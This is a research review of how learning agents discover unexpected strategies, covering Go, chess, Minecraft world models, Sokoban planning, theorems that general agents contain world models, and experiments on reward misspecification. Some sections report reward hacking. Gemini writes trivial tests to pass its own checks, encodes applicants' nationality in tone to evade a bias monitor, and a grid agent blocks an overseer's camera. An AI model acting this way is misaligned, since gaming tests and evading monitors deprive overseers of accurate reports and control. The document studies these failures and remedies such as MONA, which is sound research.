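The version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol in 2016 had first learned from human games, so its move probabilities reflected what an expert would play. According to DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, Move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. It was a *shoulder hit*, which players normally make on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Silver recalls that some Go players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake.

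The bonus in the search formula can lead a program to such a move. If another move has a probability of one-half, its bonus starts out 5,000 times as large. But once the search has followed that likelier move 4,999 times, its bonus is no larger than that of a 1 in 10,000 move that the search has never followed. The search will then try the unlikely move if the two otherwise look equally good, and it will do so sooner if the likelier move turns out badly. After that, the choice depends on the evaluations. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that the move must have had a very high action value to overcome its low probability. That value came from a network that judged positions and from quick simulated games played to the end.

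AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess and the Japanese game shogi. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the program went from random play to a superhuman level in both games within 24 hours. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many human chess concepts emerged in its network during training.

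Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players lack. They compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred in a position with a worse one that it had also considered. Let z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ be the lists of numbers inside its network at step t of each. They then looked for the simplest direction v that separates the two:

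minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

The term ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small removes irrelevant detail. A direction counted as a useful concept if examples of it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero play similar positions better. A further test kept only concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried chess puzzles based on 13 of these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and afterwards tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

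| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Performance improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster suggested moving a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move next to the enemy king, then retreated the bishop to the same square. The pawn's new position allowed a queen sacrifice several moves later that would otherwise have lost the game.

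The study had only four players, who all went through the same stages, so there was no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty and that the solutions may simply have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. But the first round of puzzles shows that world champions can miss strong plans in a game whose rules they know perfectly. They knew which position would follow from any move, but they either had no reason to examine the moves in these plans or misjudged the positions those moves led to.

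Poker players had a similar experience with the program Libratus, which beat top professionals in 2017. It sometimes bet about $10,000 when there was only $100 or $200 to win. Such bets had always been legal, but strong players associated them with bad play and ignored them, as Libratus's developer Noam Brown explains in *AI Finds A Way*. These bets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

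### Practice inside a learned model

Most environments do not come with exact rules, so an agent has to learn a model before it can look ahead. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) applies this approach to Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and make tools from them. The paper's agent, Dreamer 4, had to obtain a diamond without practising in the game. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get one.

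The action set is fixed but large, with 23 keyboard inputs that are each on or off and 121 categories of mouse movement. These allow 2²³ × 121, or about a billion, combinations at every step, which is far too many for random trial to work.

Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, in three phases:

1. A world model learned to predict the next video frames from the previous frames and the player's actions.
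2. The agent learned to imitate the players on 20 tasks, such as gathering materials or making a particular tool, and to predict when a task would bring a reward.
3. The agent practised inside the model. Starting from recorded situations, it chose actions, the model generated what would happen, and the learned reward predictor scored the results. Training made actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, and less likely if they turned out worse.

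Hafner and colleagues then ran 1,000 hour-long trials in the real game, each in a new random world. Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of them, an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and obtained a diamond in 0.7 per cent. An agent built on Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model, and trained only to imitate the players, made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent.

The second and third phases allow a cleaner comparison. During practice, Hafner and colleagues froze the network that contains the world model and adjusted only the parts that choose actions and estimate future reward, so the agent had the same world model before and after practice. After practice, it succeeded more often and reached the milestones sooner, with larger improvements on harder milestones. Two agents with equally accurate models can therefore have different strategies because one has practiced more with its model.

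Dreamer 4 is weaker evidence about inventing strategies than about learning them. The recordings showed people carrying out the tasks, and during the trials a fixed list of prompts specified which task the agent should attempt next. Its predecessor, Dreamer 3, had no human examples. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every Dreamer 3 agent trained on Minecraft discovered diamonds within 100 million steps. But those steps took place in the actual game, so the agents could find out directly where their models were wrong.

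To test Dreamer 4's model, a person attempted 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person succeeded at 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. That earlier model tended to fill the scene with structures nobody had built. Dreamer 4's model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

The model also needed little information about the controls, because most of what it learned was about the game itself. When Hafner and colleagues supplied the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it predicted the effects of actions almost as well as with all of them, reaching 85 per cent of full accuracy on one measure of picture quality and 100 per cent on another. In another test, they supplied actions only for the game's ordinary landscape, and the model still reached about three-quarters of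 full accuracy in two strange regions that it had seen only in videos without recorded actions.

### Strategies that exist only in the model

An agent that practises in a learned model can also discover things that are not true of the real environment. In David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), an agent practised dodging monsters' fireballs in a learned version of a game. It found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting. If a fireball began to form anyway, the agent could extinguish it by moving in a certain way.

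Neither trick works in the real game. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a second version of the paper, reports that a policy of this kind achieves the perfect score of 2,100 most of the time inside the model but does worse than a random policy in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually visits situations unlike those the model learned from, where its predictions are wrong. The search for a high score leads the agent to these situations. Suppose 1,000 plans are all really worth 0 points, and the model's estimate of each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The plan that looks best will seem to be worth about 3.2 points on average. With a million plans and an equally accurate model, the best will seem to be worth about 4.9 points, because a larger search tends to find larger errors.

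Extra search therefore usually helps in Go, because the program searches with the rules of the real game. The search can still go wrong if the network misjudges positions, but playing out the moves tends to expose these errors. In the fireball game, where the agent searches with a learned model, extra search can lead it further from what would actually happen.

One remedy is to make the model less predictable. Ha and Schmidhuber note that an agent can easily exploit a deterministic model unless the model is perfect. Their own model has an adjustable level of randomness, which affects the strategies the agent finds. They also cite work in which an agent first learned with a model and then continued with model-free methods in the real environment.

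Dreamer 4 instead uses a penalty during practice to keep its policy close to the one it learned by imitating people, and it always starts practice from recorded situations. These measures make the agent less likely to reach situations that the model predicts wrongly, but presumably also less likely to find good strategies that no player in the recordings came near.

None of these remedies prevents an agent from exploiting faults in the real environment. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* describes a simulated cheetah, trained by model-based reinforcement learning, that exploited its simulator and ended up in a well-known collection of specification gaming examples.

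### When the first attempt has to work

Some strategies can be tried only once, for instance because failure destroys a robot or alerts an opponent. An agent that learns only by trial has nothing to reinforce until it has succeeded, so its chance of completing the ten-step sequence on that one attempt would be 1 in 3.6 trillion.

An agent that can predict consequences can discover which actions would fail without taking them. AlphaGo could judge Move 37 by examining the continuations before playing it against Lee Sedol. Likewise, DeepSeek-R1-Zero predicted that a checker would accept an empty model file before it submitted one. Hafner and colleagues give a similar reason for training without access to the game, since letting a half-trained robot practise in the physical world is often unsafe.

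With exact rules, a search that covers every relevant continuation can guarantee that a plan will work. With a learned model, success depends on the accuracy of the predictions behind the plan. If a plan relies on ten predictions, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, and one error is enough to ruin it, it will work about 60 per cent of the time. The true figure is likely to be lower if the agent chose the plan from among many, because it will tend to pick plans that look good only because of prediction errors.

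An agent that can observe and correct itself as it acts does not need such accurate predictions. Dreamer 4 saw the real screen before every action, so it did not have to predict 24,000 steps in a row. Even so, it obtained a diamond in fewer than one trial in a hundred. Finding a strategy that has to work the first time therefore requires prediction and a search that uses it, and a learned model does not guarantee success.

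This does not rule out agents built without a model. Such an agent can practise on thousands of similar problems and then solve a new one at the first attempt. Whether it does so by prediction depends on what it learned, and we cannot tell that from its training method.

### A planner inside a model-free agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internal workings of an agent of this kind in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. Its only actions are moving up, down, left and right. It cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

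The agent has no explicit world model. Its designers gave it a neural network with a memory laid out like the board, and the network runs three rounds of computation before each move. It learned by model-free reinforcement learning over 250 million steps. Earlier research had shown that agents of this type play better with extra time to compute, and that they outperform MuZero, a program that plans with an explicit learned model, at Sokoban. But these results could have had explanations other than planning.

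Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets those evaluations influence what it does. They tested for planning in three stages.

They first checked whether the agent's memory contained information about its future actions. They trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to use the memory to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square, if ever, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each probe used only the 32 numbers stored for one square in one layer of the network, and had just 160 adjustable numbers, so it could hardly have computed the answers without that information already in the memory. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board.

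The researchers then drew these predictions as arrows on the board and watched how they changed. The arrows formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In one example, the agent began with an obvious route, found that it was blocked and replaced it with a longer one. Several paths often grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Bush and colleagues compare this to *bidirectional search*, a standard planning method that works from both ends of a problem.

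Finally, they found that altering the plans in the agent's memory could steer it into forming and carrying out different ones. This is the strongest evidence because it shows that the agent uses the plans. Without this test, the probes could have been detecting a by-product of some other way of choosing moves.

The results come from one agent in one game, and the layout of its memory suits a board made of squares. The probes also show less than a full world model, which by the definition used here must predict the result of every action in every state. They show only the agent's predictions of what will happen if it follows its current plan. Richens and colleagues prove a more general connection between capable agents and world models, but their proof depends on its own assumptions.

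Still, the experiment shows that agents that find strategies by trial can't be neatly separated from agents that find them by prediction. Nobody programmed the Sokoban agent to plan. It learned to look ahead through trial and error, because training favoured networks that solved more puzzles and looking ahead was one way to do that. The agent then used this planning method on puzzles it had not seen in training.

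## What is proved about world models in general agents

The evidence that the Sokoban agent plans came from examining one network. Richens and colleagues instead prove that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals, including many long tasks, must learn a model of its environment, however it was built or trained. Anyone who can set the agent goals and observe its first action for each can work out the environment's transition function. For such agents, the theorem counts against Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model, so a machine that keeps sensing and reacting might never need to learn one.

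### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities must stay constant over time, and the agent must be able to reach any state from any other. The agent observes the whole state and makes no random choices.

The Boat Race board meets these conditions if we ignore the step counter. Sokoban does not, because the player cannot undo some pushes. The theorem also does not apply to any other environment where an agent can do permanent damage, which is a significant gap for designers who worry about side effects.

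The agent receives a goal as well as its observations, and its choice of action can depend on both. The simplest goal is to be in a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are lists of such sub-goals that the agent has to achieve in order. The number of sub-goals, n, is the goal's *depth*. Depth differs from the horizon because a sub-goal that only has to be achieved eventually can take any number of steps.

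A goal can also offer alternatives. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent's *failure rate* δ measures how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n,

P(the agent achieves it) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves it)

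If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 45 per cent of the time.

### How a choice between two goals reveals a probability

Suppose that a sticky drawer opens with probability 0.3 when a robot pulls it. An observer who does not know this number can find it by giving the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- step left now, then pull the closed drawer ten times and have it open at most k times
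- step right now, then pull the closed drawer ten times and have it open more than k times

The robot's first step commits it to one alternative. It can't affect how often the drawer opens, so its best choice is the alternative that is more likely to come true:

| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Best first step |
|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
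| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The observer repeats the test with larger and larger values of k until the robot switches from right to left. An optimal robot switches at k = 3, so the observer estimates the probability as 0.3, which happens to be exactly right. A less competent robot may switch a little too early or too late. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate would be between 0.2 and 0.4. With a failure rate of 0.1, it would have to switch at 3.

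The observer can recover the whole transition function by repeating this procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. For each transition, the proof uses only about as many goals as there are values of k to try, so the robot does not need to be good at every possible goal.

### How accurate the recovered model is

If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the observer's estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

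|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, the limit is √(0.5/45), or about 0.11. A goal of depth 51 involves 25 trials, because each trial takes two sub-goals and the first step takes one. The limit falls as the depth increases:

| Depth n | P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 | P = 0.5, δ = 0.9 | P = 0.001, δ = 0.1 |
|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| 51 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.0067 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.0021 |
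| 5,001 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.0007 |

An agent can therefore fail often and still contain an accurate model. If an agent is a tenth as successful as the best possible agent at goals of depth 501, the upper limit on its model's error is about the same as for an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 51. The actual error may be much smaller. Richens and colleagues show that when the failure rate δ is small and the goal depth n is large, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

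### Agents that look one step ahead

The formula gives no limit for n = 1, because it would divide by zero. This could mean that agents with such short goals need no world model, or that the proof is too weak to show that they need one. A second theorem settles the question for *myopic* agents, whose goals must be met immediately after their first action. Even if a myopic agent makes the best choice for every such goal, its choices place no limit on any transition probability.

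The proof uses an environment where all actions have the same effect. If the drawer is as likely to open when pushed as when pulled, an agent that always pulls acts optimally, whether the drawer opens 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent.

The second theorem shows that a ranking of actions is enough for a myopic agent, which pursues only immediate goals. If pulling works better than pushing, the agent has to pull, but it does not need to know how often pulling works. Longer goals can require the probabilities themselves, for example when the agent has to choose between trying for one opening and trying for ten failures in a row.

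### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in any state. Agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. On average, that is between 5 and 100 tries of each action in each state. The researchers then gave the agents goals with two alternatives and recovered a transition function from their first actions. The average error, over ten agents for each amount of experience, was:

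| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The recovered model improved with experience at every goal depth. Deeper goals helped at first but made almost no difference beyond a depth of 100. Presumably, the procedure had recovered the agent's beliefs almost exactly at that depth, and most of the remaining error was in the beliefs themselves.

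Every agent failed completely at some goals, so their worst failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked, provided the agents' average failure rate on deep goals was low. This matters because real agents are also likely to be very good at some goals and hopeless at others.

However, Richens and colleagues built these agents with an explicit world model and had them use it to choose actions. The recovery procedure had no access to that model, but the agents were already known to have one. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure works but provides no evidence about whether model-free agents learn world models.

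### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The first is that the agent makes no random choices. For randomised agents, the failure rate has to be below one-half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would always do at least half as well as the best agent, yet its choices would carry no information. The error limit is also looser. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 501, compared with 0.11 and 0.03 in the original theorem.

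The other assumption is that the agent sees the whole state. The result holds without it, even if all states look identical to the agent. One reason is that the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. Another is that the goals have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach every state, so after its first choice, wandering is as good as any other way of achieving the goals in the proof. Cifuentes points out that the result would fail if the goals referred to what the agent observes, because if everything looked the same, an agent could be optimal without knowing anything about its environment.

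This also shows that the goals in the proof require little ingenuity. Only the first step takes any knowledge, and it amounts to a bet on a transition probability. An agent that wins such bets about every transition unsurprisingly contains the probabilities. The substantial claim is that a generally competent agent must be able to win them, which follows from defining general competence as success at every goal up to a certain depth. The theorem does not show that finding a clever strategy requires the same knowledge.

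Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The original goals have to list every possible order of successes and failures, which for 25 trials is 2²⁵, or about 34 million sequences. The simpler goals have only two alternatives, a run of successes or a run of failures, much like the goals Richens and colleagues used in their experiment.

For example, suppose the drawer opens with probability 0.1. An optimal agent would rather bet on 21 failures in a row (probability 0.109) than on one success, but it would rather bet on one success than on 22 failures in a row (probability 0.098). An observer who sees the agent switch its bet between 21 and 22 failures can calculate that the drawer opens with a probability between 0.0996 and 0.1027. Cifuentes proves that with goals like these, the error for agents that make no random choices shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the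 1/√n in the original limit.

### One exploit compared with many goals

The theorem covers agents that can pursue many different goals. The boat-racing agent and the *Q\*bert* agents had only one goal, a high score, so nobody could have offered them a choice of goals and observed what they did. The boat agent could have circled the lagoon very well without being able to predict what its controls would do on the rest of the course.

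*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that even general agents have such gaps. Its example is tasks on websites, where success often depends on a single step, such as logging in. An agent that predicts this step correctly may succeed even if it is completely wrong about parts of the environment that don't affect the task.

They also prove that if an agent is suboptimal and chooses actions using only its goal and the current state, no bound below 1 on its failure rate can hold at every depth. This result is narrow because it covers only agents that cannot remember which sub-goals they have already achieved. But it is a reminder that "general" in this literature has to mean general up to some depth.

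Lu and colleagues deal with uneven ability by certifying an agent's model one transition at a time, using only goals whose best possible chance of success depends on that transition. Their procedure takes the true transition probability as an input, so an auditor could use it to check an agent against a known environment but not to learn about an unknown one.

These results support only part of the claim that inventing options is having a richer world model. An agent that is competent at many long goals must contain a world model, though an agent could find a single exploit without one. The theorem also does not show that an agent with an accurate model will find good strategies. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate model makes it possible to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective without further experience, but the agent still has to compute that policy. In chess,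 the rules give every player a perfect model of the board, and most of the difficulty lies in working out how to play well.

The theorem also does not show that an agent uses its model to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. In principle, an agent could simply look up each action in an enormous table listing the best action for every goal and history. An observer could still recover the transition function from this table. To show that the Sokoban agent used its plans, researchers had to alter them and see whether its behaviour changed.

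Richens and colleagues take the states and actions as given, so their theorem does not cover how an agent acquires a new concept or notices an action it had overlooked. In the drawer example, the observer must already have the concepts of an open drawer and of pulling. In the hide-and-seek game, the simulator's coordinates could always describe a seeker on top of a moving box, but an agent that correctly predicted the effect of every small push would still have had to think of using a box as a vehicle.

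### Unlikely results and unvisited states

Richens and colleagues write that agents with limited ability need only "relatively sparse world models covering the more common transitions". "Common" here means probable once the agent is in the right state and takes the right action. The error limit does not depend on how often the agent visits that state, so an agent may still need to know about bugs that almost never occur in play.

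Suppose a slot machine in a game pays out once in a thousand pulls, and an agent plays it every minute. With P = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, the limit at depth 51 is 0.0067, nearly seven times the probability. The agent could therefore behave as if the machine never paid out. The limit falls below 0.001 only when the depth exceeds about 2,200.

A game might have a bug that occurs whenever a player makes ten particular joystick movements in a row. A player choosing at random would almost never trigger it. But if the game involves no chance, each of those movements has only one possible result, so P is 1, P(1 − P) is 0, and the theorem's error bound is 0. This is because an agent with a failure rate below 1 can never choose an impossible alternative when the other is possible.

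So an agent that met the theorem's conditions would have to know exactly how the bug works, even if nobody had ever seen it, but could be ignorant of a payout it had experienced many times. Many game bugs are probably like this one, because the program always produces them in certain situations, but ordinary play rarely reaches those situations. The controller inputs that started new games inside *Super Mario World* are an extreme example.

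Real agents do not know about all such bugs. This does not contradict the theorem, because an agent that has never come near a bug would fail at goals that involve it and so would not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem describes what an agent would know if it were competent everywhere, but not how it would find out. Designers therefore cannot assume that a more capable agent will be unaware of a bug just because the bug is rare in ordinary play.

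### What counts as a world model

All of these results use "world model" in the narrow sense of estimates of every transition probability. The term has no settled meaning, according to Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. Zhu's own definition covers any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. The Boat Race board shows how different the candidates are:

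| Meaning of "world model" | Example on the board |
|:--|:--|
| Estimates of every transition | The 32 predictions of where each move leads |
| A representation of the current state | The agent's square |
| Predictions that ignore the agent's actions | "The top arrow usually comes after the start", learned from watching games |
| Any learned representation that helps with decisions | Arguably, the model-free learner's 32 values |

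Under the last meaning, the claim that inventing options requires a richer world model is nearly true by definition, because any agent that learns a new strategy has learned something that helps with decisions. The claim would then hold even for the agent that stumbled into the two-square loop, but it would no longer explain how that agent differs from one that worked out the loop in advance. Under the first meaning, the claim could be false, so it is worth testing.

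A similar problem affects a well-known 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good regulator makes no random choices. The theorem's definition of a model is so weak that a regulator that always did the same thing could count as one.

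On the third meaning, a world model could improve without giving an agent any new strategies. Zhu explains that a program trained on videos without recorded actions learns what tends to happen next, averaged over the actions of the people or machines in them. To use such predictions, an agent also has to learn which of its own actions would bring about the predicted events.

"Richer" is ambiguous too. A model that predicts most of what an agent will see can still miss the detail a decision depends on, and a much simpler model may contain everything the agent needs. Zhu gives the extreme case of a program that represents every situation by the same number. It can predict its next representation perfectly, but the prediction doesn't help it choose an action.

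The designer's choice of actions also affects what a model contains. Zhu notes that if a robot's actions are target positions and separate software moves the motors, the robot's model describes the robot and that software together. If the robot controlled the motors directly, it would need to learn a different transition function, even though its body and surroundings would be the same.

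## Experiments that change actions, planning horizon or task knowledge

One agent's surprising strategy shows what can happen, but to find out which feature of the set-up led to it, researchers have to change one feature and leave the rest alone. Baker and colleagues changed only the walls in hide-and-seek and kept the agents' actions the same. Other experiments have changed how finely an agent can act, how reliably its actions take effect, how many steps its training takes into account, and what it can remember about an unfamiliar task.

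### Finer control of a car

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, changed the action set itself. One of their simulations covers road traffic. Preset rules that imitate human drivers control most of the cars, and a learning agent sets the acceleration of the others. The agent can output any number a, which the researchers rounded to the nearest multiple of a step size ε:

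acceleration used = ε × round(a / ε)

A smaller ε gives a larger action set. Suppose a car can accelerate or brake at up to 3 metres per second squared, in multiples of ε. With ε = 1, it has 7 possible actions, and with ε = 0.1 it has 61. Over 270 steps, the length of a run in the traffic tests, the number of plans for one car rises from about 10²²⁸ to 10⁴⁸². All the old plans are still available, because every multiple of 1 is also a multiple of 0.1.

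The agents trained on a *proxy reward*, a convenient stand-in for what the designer wanted. The researchers separately measured the *true reward*, which in the traffic simulation was higher for short commutes and little acceleration. When the size of the agent's neural network was fixed, finer actions left the proxy reward roughly the same but lowered the true reward.

This is direct evidence that the action set matters, but the agents with finer control did not earn more of the reward they trained on. Perhaps a finer action set contains more ways to earn the same proxy reward, and nothing in training favors the ones that also serve the true objective. The rounding may also have changed how the network learned. Pan and colleagues did not test these explanations against each other. They show the result in a graph for a single network size and describe no change in driving that would explain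 it.

They do describe what happened when they enlarged the network instead. In one task, cars from a side road had to merge onto a highway, and the proxy reward was average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the side road. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the passengers in the stopped cars never reached their destinations. An agent needs no fine control to stop a car, so coarse actions would not have prevented this.

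The other changes had similar effects:

| Change | Simulation | Proxy reward | True reward |
|:--|:--|:--|:--|
| Larger network | All four, with nine proxies | Usually rose | Fell for five proxies |
| Longer training | The Atari game *Riverraid* | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Finer actions | Traffic | About the same | Fell |
| More accurate observations | A pandemic | About the same | Fell slightly |

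In four of the five harmful cases with larger networks, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size, so tests of smaller ones would have given little warning.

More capable agents sometimes did better on the true reward. In *Riverraid*, the player flies a plane along a river and shoots at enemies. One proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks shot less but flew better, and they scored more because they lived long enough to pass more checkpoints. Some agents avoided shooting by exploiting a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start while the game carried on.

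These networks were small even for 2022, and one used as a trusted baseline had a single layer of four units. The experiment shows that a finer action set can make the outcome worse, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a modern agent.

### Actions that sometimes repeat

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) kept the 18 Atari actions but changed how the game carries them out, to stop agents from succeeding with memorised joystick moves.

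Researchers tested an algorithm called the Brute, which relies on memorised sequences. It stores every history it has experienced as a branch of a tree, together with the reward and the screen that followed. It replays the best sequence found so far and occasionally tries a random move in case that leads to something better. In an earlier test, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 Atari games.

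The researchers countered it with *sticky actions*. On each frame, the game carries out the agent's new action with probability 1 − ς and repeats the previous action with probability ς. They set ς to 0.25. The chance that the old action lasts for exactly k extra frames is

ςᵏ(1 − ς)

so the average delay is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds. A human player would hardly notice. But a memorised sequence that changes the joystick position 100 times has only a 0.75¹⁰⁰ chance of running without any delay, which is about one in three trillion.

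For comparison, the researchers tested DQN, a well-known model-free agent that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action from the last few screens. Each agent trained for 50 million frames, with these average scores over its last 100 games:

| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|:--|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
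| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost between 62 and 100 per cent of its score. DQN lost at most 11 per cent and improved slightly in two games. A third agent, which estimated values from hand-designed features of the screen, lost between 1 and 19 per cent.

*Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for such experiments, later reported a similar result. Sticky actions usually lowered the scores of DQN and of a stronger agent called Rainbow, but Rainbow still scored higher.

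The Brute is a model-based planner, whereas DQN has no explicit model. The Brute predicts exactly what will follow any history it has seen, but a single repeated move puts it in a history it has probably never seen, where it has no record to predict from. Its records are far from a world model in the sense used here, which has to cover every state. DQN, by contrast, can treat a slightly different screen much like a familiar one.

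Machado and colleagues rejected the simpler remedy of starting each game with a random number of idle steps. The game is still deterministic after the idle steps, so methods like the Brute still do well, and an agent can still exploit a bug that requires perfect timing, as in their example of *Q\*bert*. The *Q\*bert* agents that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained faced only random idle steps, so it is unclear whether the million-point bug those agents exploited would work with sticky actions.

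Sticky actions also don't prevent strategies that tolerate small delays. An agent circling for points, as in the boat race, can correct its course after a late turn.

### Training that counts only the next step

Sticky actions make long, precise sequences unreliable. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead removes the incentive to learn certain long strategies. It targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward through an unwanted strategy of at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone.

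In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours an action if it leads to high rewards later. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action only on

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. An agent can still learn a long plan, but only if each step looks good to the overseer.

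In the first of three environments, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program. It received one reward for writing correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well, and another for passing its own tests with short code. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write trivial tests. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times using a list that was already sorted, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten training runs with each method, MONA agents earned less training reward but did better on hidden tests.

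In the second environment, the same model summarised a loan application and then decided whether to grant the loan using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

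0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

MONA agents scored about that much. Ordinary agents scored more and still avoided the monitor's penalties. They had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant's nationality was the one rejected in the data, and then to use that tone when deciding. Changing only the nationality in an application sharply reduced the ordinary agents' performance but not the MONA agents'.

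In these two environments, both methods used the same rewards, and each task had only two steps. The methods differed in whether the reward for the second step affected how the agent learned the first. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that in the programming task both kinds of agent tried reward hacks during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

The third environment allows a finer comparison of planning horizons. An agent on a small grid with two boxes earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects one there. The agent can hack the game by first blocking the camera with a box, then pushing both boxes into the hole. Suppose the intended plan takes 6 steps and the hack takes 20. The intended plan earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 points and the hack earns 2 − 0.20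 = 1.80. An agent that counts the rewards of all 20 steps prefers the hack, but one that counts only the first 10 has no reason to begin it.

The researchers varied the horizon from 1 step to the full 50. With good approval, agents with a horizon of 1 pushed in one box and stopped, while agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, agents remained safe at longer horizons.

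This experiment bears on the claim that inventing options is having a richer world model. Farquhar and colleagues calculated each agent's policy from the grid's exact transition function, so every agent had the same perfect predictions. The agents found different strategies because they planned over different numbers of steps. Richens and colleagues' theorem on myopic agents shows that an agent with only immediate goals need not know the transition probabilities. This experiment shows that such an agent may make little use of even a perfect model.

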